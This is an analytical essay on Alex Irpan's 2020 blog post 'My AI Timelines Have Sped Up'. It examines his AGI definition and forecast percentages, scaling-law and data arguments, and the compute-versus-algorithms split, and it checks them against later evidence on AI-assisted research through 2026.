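# Alex Irpan's 2020 post "My AI Timelines Have Sped Up"

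## The forecast and its definition of AGI

*My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* is a blog post of 18 August 2020 by Alex Irpan, then a robot-learning researcher at Google. It forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, will arrive. Irpan's forecast, or AI timeline, gives the years by which he thinks AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The post compares this timeline with the one he held in 2015 and explains why he had come to expect AGI sooner.

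Irpan was a machine learning researcher when he wrote the post. He finished a computer science degree at Berkeley in 2016, then joined Google through its AI Residency, a research training programme. On his profile page, he describes his field as machine learning for robots and says his most popular post by far is about why deep reinforcement learning, his own speciality, doesn't work. According to Irpan's *Switching to AI Safety* (2024), he spent eight years on the robotics team before moving to AI safety at Google DeepMind. His blog, Sorta Insightful, turned five on the day he published the timelines post. In his anniversary note, *Five Years* (2020), he linked to the new post and invited readers to tell him why he was an idiot or why he was right.

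The post uses terms from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data, so nobody has to write out its rules by hand. Most current systems are neural networks. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error, or the best size of its training set, changes with parameters, data or compute. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making existing kinds of model larger will solve most of the remaining problems on the way to AGI. Much of the argument over it in the summer of 2020 concerned GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

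### What counts as AGI

Irpan defines AGI as an AI system that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable ...". He prefers this definition because it focuses on what would change society most and leaves open how researchers build such a system. A system could meet the definition without learning the way people do, and without anyone agreeing that it "understands" anything.

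In a January 2024 follow-up, Irpan clarified that the 95% could mean either AI doing all the work of 95% of people or AI doing 95% of everyone's work. Suppose 100 workers each have 100 equally valuable tasks. In the first case, 95 workers have nothing left to do and five carry on as before. In the second, all 100 still have work, but only the five tasks each that AI does worse. AI does 9,500 of the 10,000 tasks in both cases, so both meet Irpan's definition. Irpan adds in an appendix to the follow-up that the 95% includes physical work, so a system that could do all keyboard work but no physical work would fall short.

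When readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, took up the post, one of them objected that nobody could measure this. Two hundred years ago most work was farming, and machines have since taken over, by this reader's guess, more than 95% of what people then did. Yet people went on working, at other things, and farming takes up nowhere near 95% of spending. So what would an observer in 2045 actually check? The reader tried out several answers:

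- Unemployment could reach 95%.
- Spending on compute could reach 20 times total wages, which would make it about 95% of the two combined.
- Computers could be doing 95% of the jobs that people do today.

The reader found the spending test clear but doubted that Irpan meant it, and thought it might never be met even if AI far surpassed human ability. Plentiful compute is cheap, so machines could do most of the work while earning a small share of the money.

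Irpan's wording fits the last of these best, with tasks in place of whole jobs. The phrase "matches or exceeds humans at" compares performance at a task, which has no fixed relation to what anyone pays for it. The 2024 clarification nearly rules out the unemployment test, since it allows AGI to arrive while everybody still has some work. Unemployment is also hard to define precisely. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic complained that nobody can say what makes a person "permanently unemployable" rather than just unemployed, and that such milestones become less useful as they get close. The reply was that no more precise definition would serve the same purpose.

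The farming example doesn't quite work, because many special-purpose machines replaced farm labour, rather than an AI system. But it points to an omission, since Irpan never says which list of tasks counts. If the list is whatever people earn money from at the time, it shifts towards tasks machines do badly, and the 95% threshold can keep moving further away for as long as people find new work. Fixing the list at 2020 seems the more sensible reading and at least makes the test coherent, though someone would still have to decide whether to weight tasks by hours or by wages.

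The definition is also in some tension with Irpan's reason for choosing it, because it is based on what AI can do, while social change depends on what people use AI for. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. It gives a naive median of ten years for the same lag with AI, which equals the largest change Irpan made to any of his dates.

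### The two forecasts

| Chance that AGI exists | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | by 2045 (30 years ahead) | by 2035 (15 years ahead) | 10 years earlier |
| 50% | by 2050 (35 years ahead) | by 2045 (25 years ahead) | 5 years earlier |
| 90% | by 2070 (55 years ahead) | by 2070 (50 years ahead) | none |

Irpan warns readers not to expect an argument for these particular years, because both the years and the size of the shift come from "a gut feeling". He gives reasons for the direction of the change (better research tools, less dependence on hand-labelled data, a larger role for compute) and tells readers to use them to choose their own adjustment.

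In the anniversary note of the same day, Irpan scored four forecasts he had made a year earlier about which blog posts he would finish by the end of 2019. He had given them odds of 20%, 25%, 35% and 50%, and finished none. He called his calibration "awful", which is a bit harsh, because if the four were independent, he had about a one in five chance of finishing none. These results are only slight evidence of how reliable his gut probabilities are, and they reveal little about his AGI forecast, since there are no past outcomes to learn from on that subject.

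Irpan gives an explicit argument for one part of the revision, the wider gap between the 10% year and the 90% year. He increased it from 25 years to 35 because machine learning had surprised him more often since 2015 than he thought it should have. Three of the surprises concern ways of training a model.

Unsupervised learning had improved much faster than Irpan expected. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples that people have labeled with the correct answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "bus". Unsupervised learning uses no human labels. For instance, a model can learn by predicting the next piece of a text. (Some researchers call that case self-supervised, but here "unsupervised" covers both.) Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward signal, had gone a little better than he expected. Transfer learning, which uses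 what a model learned on one task to help it learn another faster, had gone worse. Without it, a robot would have to learn every chore from scratch and would be of little use.

Surprises in both directions are a good reason to be less sure, but not a reason to shift the forecast in a particular direction. Irpan widened his interval on one side only, making the 10% year a decade earlier and leaving the 90% year at 2070. Someone who had learned only that the field was hard to predict would presumably have moved the 90% year later as well, particularly since Irpan grants a real possibility that AGI is never viable. The wider interval therefore reflects a judgement that progress is faster, which has to be supported by the other arguments in the post.

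Irpan also corrected what looks like a plain mistake in his 2015 forecast, which had put 40% of the probability in the five years from 2045 to 2050 and spread the next 40% over twenty years. In 2020 he called that split "absurdly skewed". The new forecast spreads the first 40% over ten years and the next 40% over twenty-five.

### An odd shape

Some readers thought he hadn't corrected it enough. One wrote on LessWrong that it seemed strange to give AGI a 10% chance in the next 15 years and then a 40% chance in the 10 years after that. The reader thought this required a rather strong view of how the next two decades will go, and would have put the chance for the first 15 years substantially higher.

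The complaint is easier to judge after converting the forecast into a yearly chance, meaning the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Irpan did not do this, so the figures below are calculated from his percentages, assuming for simplicity that the yearly chance stays constant between the dates he names. If the probability that AGI has not yet arrived falls from A to B over n years, the yearly chance is 1 − (B/A)^(1/n). For example, that probability falls from 90% to 50% between 2035 and 2045, so the yearly chance is 1 − (0.5/0.9)^(1/10), or 5.7%.

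| Forecast | Up to the 10% year | From the 10% to the 50% year | From the 50% to the 90% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.35% a year (2015–2045) | 11% a year (2045–2050) | 7.7% a year (2050–2070) |
| 2020 | 0.7% a year (2020–2035) | 5.7% a year (2035–2045) | 6.2% a year (2045–2070) |

In the 2020 forecast, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, jumps about eightfold at 2035 and changes smoothly after that. The 2015 forecast was much less smooth. The chance jumped more than thirtyfold and then fell after 2050, as if AGI would become less likely because it hadn't arrived by then.

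It is reasonable for the yearly chance of AGI to rise as hardware, money and ideas accumulate, but a steady rise gives different numbers from Irpan's. If the yearly chance starts at zero in 2020 and rises in a straight line, just steeply enough to reach his cumulative 50% by 2045, the cumulative chance is 22% by 2035, more than double his 10%, and 94% by 2070, close to his figure. A constant yearly chance from 2020 with the same median would give 34% by 2035. To keep both his 10% and his 50%, Irpan would need some reason to expect a turning point in the mid-2030s, and he gives none in the post. I suspect that each of his three round numbers felt right separately, which doesn't guarantee that they fit a sensible curve. In 2024 Irpan raised the figure for 2035 to 25%.

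Plotting the forecast made the jump easy to see, which prompted some LessWrong readers to set up a thread where people could draw and compare their own timelines, with Irpan's two as the worked example. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a write-up by one of the organisers, 14 people took part. Their combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had its median in June 2047, two years after Irpan's. Its most likely date was in November 2033, in the period to which Irpan had given 0.7% a year. The individual medians ranged from 2030 to some time after 2100, probably in part because the thread left "human-level AGI" undefined and people used different definitions. One commenter thought the numbers were meaningless because AGI could be anything from a collection of systems that replaces most menial jobs, succeeding a little over half the time, to a system that does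 everything any human can do at no extra cost. Irpan's definition lies somewhere between the two.

The month after Irpan's post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that its numbers were still very much in flux. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a sufficiently capable model, using the human brain as one reference point, and when somebody could afford that much. She gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

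Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the industrial revolution's. She pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. This excludes the physical work that Irpan's 95% includes, so her target is easier in that respect, yet her median is five years later. Extending Irpan's yearly chances one year past 2035 gives 15% by 2036, the same as Cotra's figure. Her yearly chance increases less sharply than his, from about 1% until 2036 to 3.7% from then until 2050. The agreement on 2036 is weak confirmation at best, since Irpan thanks Cotra, among others, for comments on earlier drafts of his post.

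Cotra's more elaborate model did not make her date reliable either. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, judges that her report got most of its premises right and still put AGI some twenty years too late. It attributes the error mainly to one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the later measurements the essay relies on put them at about 200%. She had taken her figure largely from a single paper on image classifiers, adjusted it by judgement, and said she had spent less time thinking about it than about any of the model's other three main components.

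## Better tools and less need for labelled data

Cotra underestimated how fast researchers' methods would improve. Irpan thought he had made a similar mistake in 2015, and he gives this as his first reason for bringing forward the dates by which he puts the chance of AGI at 10% and 50%.

### Judging the future by today's tools

He found the mistake in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about the dangers of AI. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students in groups tended to stay put for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear. Yudkowsky thinks nothing will do the same for AGI, and that even a few years before it arrives, people will still be able to argue that it is far away.

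Irpan heard that summary from an acquaintance and decided he could skip the essay. He already knew the cautionary tales, such as the Go programmer Rémi Coulom predicting that superhuman Go was about ten years away, two years before DeepMind's AlphaGo achieved it. When Irpan read the essay years later, out of boredom, the part he found useful was missing from the summary. Yudkowsky suggests that many researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard it is to get anything working with their current tools. They conclude that AGI is out of reach, forgetting that the tools will improve.

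Irpan's example comes from computer vision. Researchers used to describe images with SIFT features, which pick out distinctive points in a picture using hand-designed rules. Convolutional neural networks, which learn from data what to look for, made SIFT obsolete. People still have to tune the design of the network by hand, but the results are far better. Irpan's robots need to see before they can do anything, so he uses vision researchers' finished applications as tools, and his field advanced because of work that others had done for other reasons.

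He adds that such gains multiply. To get results ten times better, a field can make one thing ten times better or ten things 1.26 times better, because 1.26^10 is about 10. The second route is often easier, particularly for ten specialists working together.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when every gain affects the whole result. Cheaper chips and more efficient training combine in this way because each lets the same budget buy more training. Time savings often don't combine this way. If ten tools each speed up a different tenth of a project by 1.26 times, the whole project goes only 1.26 times faster.

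Tools also improved before 2015, so anyone who forecast from the field's past rate of progress had already counted that improvement. Only people who forecast from the difficulty of today's work need to shorten their timelines to account for better tools. Irpan says he forecast that way, so this is a good reason for him to update and a weaker one for readers who reached their dates some other way.

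### What faster coding does for research

Irpan guesses that if better tools let a researcher code twice as fast, "that's probably 1.5x as much research output", more or less depending on how often writing code holds the researcher up.

Suppose coding takes a share f of the time a project needs. Doubling coding speed cuts the total time to 1 − f/2 of what it was. For output to rise to 1.5 times its old level, the total time has to fall to two thirds, so the guess implies that f is also two thirds. In this model, even instant coding would at most triple a researcher's output, because the other third of the work would take as long as before.

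Nobody could test this in 2020, but by 2026 AI tools had changed programming enough for Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) to measure something close to it in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

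If coding were two thirds of the work, Irpan's figure, the simple model predicts that 2.8 times the commits would produce 1.75 times the releases. Releases rose to only 1.3 times their earlier level, which implies that coding was a little over a third of the work and that doubling its speed would multiply output by about 1.2. The shortfall is larger still when measured by lines of code, which went up seventeenfold. Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps that remain, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. Irpan had half expected this, since he thought design, checking and debugging would stay with people for a while.

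A software release is a poor proxy for a research result, though. A researcher can throw away code after one experiment and never has to launch anything, so some of those human steps matter less. But experiments take time and computing power however fast somebody writes the code. The more direct evidence from AI labs is conflicting.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it. Yet Google's October 2026 safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

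The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if each advance is harder to find than the last. A lab may then need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, so AI would be a major factor even though progress wasn't accelerating. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company that sells AI, while the safety report was written to assess the question, so the report is the better guide to the rate of progress.

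Anthropic has a similar share of AI-written code but shows a different pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the share at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks looking at the company's internal data and talking to staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

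The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other labs. Outsiders can't check it properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Still, two labs where AI writes most of the code have reported very different effects on research, so the share of code written by AI is evidently a bad measure of how much it speeds up research.

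One reason may be that a lab's overall pace responds weakly to faster researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so doubling the overall pace through better methods alone requires researchers to find them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and compute for experiments. Assuming the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to go up four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

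Irpan guesses that coding twice as fast makes a researcher 1.5 times as productive. Under the same model, that would speed up discovery by the square root of 1.5, or about 1.2 times, and the lab's overall pace by less. A gain of that size would be easy to miss at Google. A doubling would require AI to take over much more than typing code, and the evidence from outside the labs that it can do so is less impressive. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars.

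Irpan was right to expect tools that change how people do research. His figure of 1.5 was probably too high for coding help alone, but it matters less than his caveat about implementation.

### Why labels looked like the limit

Irpan's next reason concerns data labelling, which he had expected to become the bottleneck. He expected this because the successes of deep learning around 2015 relied mostly on supervised learning with large labelled datasets, and both the models and the datasets kept growing. Anyone can define a model ten times larger, and training it doesn't take ten times as many people, but collecting ten times as many labels takes roughly ten times as much human work. Better software and cheap online workers help, but people still have to supply the labels because a label records what a person thinks the right answer is.

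Reinforcement learning did not remove the need for labelled data, because people have to either check that the model isn't getting its reward by cheating or rate its behaviour themselves, which is a form of labelling.

Unsupervised learning doesn't need labelled data, but for years it mostly didn't work. Irpan writes that it was plainly the right way to learn, but "a complete waste of time" for anyone who wanted results soon. There were exceptions, such as word vectors, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers worked out from the words around it. But the usual advice was to label data for a week instead of spending a month on an unsupervised method, as the language researcher Richard Socher recommended in 2017.

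Three papers on images changed Irpan's mind. All three train a network to recognise that two altered copies of a photograph, say a crop and a recoloured version, show the same thing:

- MoCo (Momentum Contrast) teaches the network to give the two copies similar descriptions, and to tell them apart from a long queue of descriptions of other photographs.
- SimCLR drops the queue, compares each photograph with thousands of others processed at the same moment, and alters the copies more heavily.
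- BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) does without the other photographs. One network learns to predict the description that a slowly changing copy of itself gives to the altered picture.

To test such a network, researchers freeze it and train one simple layer on top to name the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With the same mid-sized network, MoCo reached 60.6% accuracy in late 2019, SimCLR 69.3% a few months later and BYOL 74.3% by June 2020. Training the whole network on labels gave about 76.5%, so the gap shrank from 16 points to two in roughly seven months.

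That test still uses over a million labels for the last layer, so it doesn't by itself show that labels are unnecessary. The SimCLR researchers tested the need for labels more directly by giving a larger network labels for only 1% of the photographs, about 13 for each kind of object. The right answer was among the network's first five guesses 85.8% of the time.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 mainly on web pages, with automatic filters to remove duplicates and poor writing, and nobody had to check each sentence. Nobody had to label the text either, because it already contained the correct answers. Irpan took GPT-3 as a sign that large models can cope with messy data. Researchers used to laugh at executives who thought that having lots of data meant having useful data, and he warned that the researchers would be proved wrong if even junk data became slightly useful.

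Human judgement returned at a later stage of training. When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT in 2022, it paid about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. Their work covered tens of thousands of prompts, a tiny amount of data compared with the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. Labels therefore remained valuable, but the number needed did not keep growing in step with model size, as Irpan had feared it would.

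### How much data a larger model needs

Irpan also asked whether a model ten times larger needs ten times the data, and found two conflicting answers.

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the best model size grows more slowly than the training set, in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.573 for image classification and about 0.72 for language. A tenfold larger image model therefore needs about 56 times the data (10^(1/0.573)), and a tenfold larger language model needs about 25 times (10^(1/0.72)). The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million labelled photographs, and a model 100 times larger would need nearly 4 billion, which is too many to label.

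Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found a much more favourable relationship, D ∝ N^0.74, where D is the amount of data and N the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times as much data. Irpan writes 4, which looks like a slip. He may have used the other paper's exponent for images, since 10^0.573 is about 3.7.

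He explains the disagreement by saying that Kaplan's group assumed a fixed compute budget, while Hestness's group trained every model until it stopped improving. That isn't where the 0.74 comes from. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's error L that contains no compute at all:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Nc, Dc, αN and αD are constants. The first term falls as the model grows and the second as the data grows. Overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and worse on anything new, stays equally mild as long as the two terms shrink in proportion. This requires D to grow in proportion to N^(αN/αD), where the fitted exponent is 0.076/0.103, or 0.74. To fit the formula, the researchers trained each model until its error on unseen text stopped falling, much as Hestness's group had done. A model with a billion parameters needed about 23 billion tokens, and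 one with ten billion needed about 126 billion.

The fixed budget applies to a different result in the same paper, which Irpan also mentions. With limited compute, it is more efficient to train a very large model briefly than to train a small one until it stops improving. In that result, the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.73 and the data as compute to the power 0.27, so a tenfold larger model needs only about 2.3 times the data. The gap between 25 and 5.5 for language must have some other cause, probably that the two groups used different kinds of network and asked different questions.

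Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the Kaplan group's answer for a fixed compute budget in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's group had planned the step sizes of every run for the same long training, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have. To test their conclusion, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat the lab's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text.

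| Result | What the data has to achieve | Data for a 10x larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hestness, images | match the best model size | 56x |
| Hestness, language | match the best model size | 25x |
| Kaplan, language | keep overfitting mild | 5.5x |
| Kaplan, language | lowest error for the compute | 2.3x |
| Chinchilla, language | lowest error for the compute | 10x |

Only the top row concerns data that people had labelled. Irpan took his "generous" factor of 4 from language models, which need no labels, and then applied it to labelling. His conclusion still holds, because he thought even a factor of 4 was a lot and was counting on unsupervised learning to remove the problem. A factor of 10 or 56 would make him rely on unsupervised learning even more.

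Text has since replaced labels as the scarce resource. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, GPT-3 would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many as it was trained on. In the 2024 version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can use extra compute to get more out of a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues did this with repeated passes, stronger safeguards against overfitting and combinations of several models. They estimated that an ordinary recipe would need about five times as much text to do as well. They worked with only 200 million tokens, so it is uncertain whether the saving holds for the largest models.

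### Images, sound and video

Irpan thought the most likely flaw in his reasoning was that unsupervised learning might be much harder outside language. Language may suit this kind of training unusually well because sentences consist of reusable parts that combine by rules. If so, he was paying too much attention to the successes. He wrote that unsupervised learning was "100% not" good enough yet.

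The doubt already looked weak for speech when he published it. Two months earlier, Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook had introduced wav2vec 2.0, which learned from 53,000 hours of unlabelled recordings. Ten minutes of transcribed speech were then enough to bring its word error rate below 5% on clear recordings from a standard test.

Learning without labels took longer to work for images. In 2025 Meta's DINOv3, trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images, beat specialised systems at tasks such as outlining objects. At naming what an image shows, it came close to the best models trained on captioned images. Meta also trained a video model that year, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of footage. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. This is roughly the sort of transfer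 Irpan had found lacking in his own field, though moving objects around on a table is much simpler than doing household chores.

Language still had a special role, since many of the most versatile image and video models learn from pictures paired with text. This pairing is cheaper than hand labelling but carries information about what people find worth mentioning. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), found that the video generator Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges and solve simple mazes without specific training for these tasks. That is the closest parallel in video to what surprised Irpan about GPT-3. Veo 3, too, learned from captioned clips, and other AI models wrote many of the captions.

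## GPT-3, compute and the path to early AGI

Irpan had already shortened his AI timelines when people began experimenting with GPT-3, and those experiments only prompted him to write down his reasons. He uses GPT-3 as an example of better tools and better unsupervised learning, so a reader unimpressed by GPT-3 could still accept much of his argument.

### What GPT-3 could and couldn't do

Irpan was struck by how many tasks GPT-3, a single text predictor, could do. A user writes the beginning of a text, called a prompt, and the model continues it. GPT-3 can therefore attempt any task that someone can phrase as a text to continue, without separate training.

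He connects this breadth to two older ideas. One is that a machine that could understand and answer every question might as well be a person, which would make language understanding as hard as AGI. The other is that compression is a proxy for intelligence, because a program has to find the patterns in a text to store it in less space. Training GPT-3 compressed a huge body of writing into a much smaller set of parameters. Irpan says many language researchers reject both ideas, but he thinks GPT-3 supports them.

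Irpan was most interested in the GPT-3 demonstrations that produced code. In July 2020, the developer Sharif Shameem showed a tool that turned a plain description of a page layout into code. Irpan wrote that if such demonstrations became five times better, he wouldn't be surprised to see them become essential for routine programming. He compared GPT-3 to early search engines. AltaVista was the eleventh most visited website in 1998, although it was worse than Google is now, and people learned to word their searches so that it worked.

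He also thought generated code could be useful in machine learning. Programs that search for better network designs can try only the options that somebody has thought of and coded. Irpan had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's robot that solved a Rubik's Cube. The robot learned in simulations with randomly varied conditions, and the paper read to him like a year-long human search for conditions to vary. Quick code generation would make each new option easy to add, though a person would still have to think of it.

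Irpan listed many flaws in GPT-3. It could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it could learn only what predicting text taught it. Users had to search for prompts that worked. It also had no intent or agency, and Irpan guessed that changing its training to add them would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds". That guess looks too pessimistic for practical purposes. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by 2022, and by 2026 programmers were using agents that work unattended.

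### A larger role for compute

In 2015 Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. He thought models then lacked several things that general intelligence needs, and he doubted that more compute would supply them. After larger models kept succeeding over the next five years, he changed the split to 65% compute and 35% algorithms. He had come to suspect that many human-like ways of learning emerge in larger models. He also suspected that people overrate their own intelligence, which would make it easier for a model to match.

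Irpan expects AGI to arrive sooner if compute plays a larger role, because demand for hardware is a stronger force than the one behind new ideas. Customers worldwide pay for faster chips, while new ideas depend on the size and growth of one research community.

The argument works only if algorithms are the slower input, because if hardware were slower, giving it a larger share would delay AGI. Assuming algorithms are slower and AGI needs a fixed amount of both, cutting the share of algorithms from 50% to 35% removes 30% of the work left for researchers. Irpan's old median of 2050 was 30 years away in 2020, so at a constant pace of research the wait would shrink to 21 years and the median would move to 2041. He moved it only to 2045, for all his reasons combined.

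AI also benefits less from world demand for chips once it accounts for a large part of that demand. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that roughly 15% of chip factories' capacity went to machine learning. AI companies could double that share fewer than three times before they needed more factories.

Although he gives compute the larger share of the credit, Irpan dislikes predicting AGI by estimating the brain's computing power and extending Moore's Law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) until hardware matches it. He says this oversimplifies and declines to explain further. One obvious problem is that it leaves out better algorithms. If hardware is 1,000 times too weak, it needs ten doublings, which take 20 years. If better algorithms also halve the required compute every eight months, the gap closes in five years.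 Cotra's forecast did allow for better algorithms, but not enough.

### Can anyone measure the split?

Irpan calls his split a "horrid simplification" because new ideas make better use of hardware, and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas. Later attempts to measure the split support this point more than they support any particular percentage.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, training compute contributed log(1,000,000)/log(22,000,000,000),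 or 58%, of that growth.

That figure is close to Irpan's 65%, but his 2015 guess has support too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that algorithms and compute had contributed about equally to progress in image classification. Image classification was one of deep learning's main successes around 2015, so both of Irpan's estimates may have been roughly right for the kind of model he had in mind at the time.

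They also explain why the division is awkward. If a researcher goes from an old model to a new one by changing one input at a time, the credit each input gets can depend on the order of the changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which capability equals the smaller of two numbers, one for the quality of the algorithms and one for training compute. Say both rise from 1 to 100. If the algorithms improve first, capability stays at 1 until compute rises too, so compute gets all the credit. If compute rises first, the algorithms get all the credit. The usual remedy, Shapley values, averages over the possible orders. Here it gives each input 50% of the credit, but capability would still not have risen at all without both changes.

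Real language models seem to behave a little like this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer components and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Together, the newer components reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. The biggest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, with Transformers, the design behind GPT-3. This gain grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

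Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, these results imply a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the move to Transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. Both changes yield larger gains as compute grows, so whether to credit the idea or the hardware is partly a matter of taste. But *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, points out that the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and argues that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

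The share also depends on which models the researchers compare. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Compute explained 32% of the differences in scores across all the models, but 88% of the score of the best recent one, GPT-4.5.

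| Source | What it divides | Share due to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | progress in image classification | 30–55% |
| Ho and colleagues | growth in effective compute for language, 2014–2023 | 58% |
| Ho and colleagues | gains in predicting text, by Shapley values | 60–95% |
| Mertens and colleagues | score differences among all 809 models | 32% |
| Mertens and colleagues | score of the best recent model | 88% |
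| Calculated from Epoch AI | yearly growth in effective compute | 27–67% |

The last row combines two rates. The Epoch AI essay's central guess is that better software, including data and later stages of training, cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year. At the central guess, compute accounts for 38% of the combined growth on a log scale.

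Irpan's 65% is therefore defensible, as are figures well above and below it. It is also a forecast about all the progress still needed for AGI, which no study of past models can settle. The measurements do support his more general point that extra compute drove much of the progress in language modeling, partly by making some of the best ideas effective.

### Another factor of 100

GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was much more capable. Irpan thought it wouldn't be too strange if another 100-fold increase helped as well. He saw no good argument for confidently ruling out that a model of that size would be "qualitatively different". This claim is modest enough that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 supports it.

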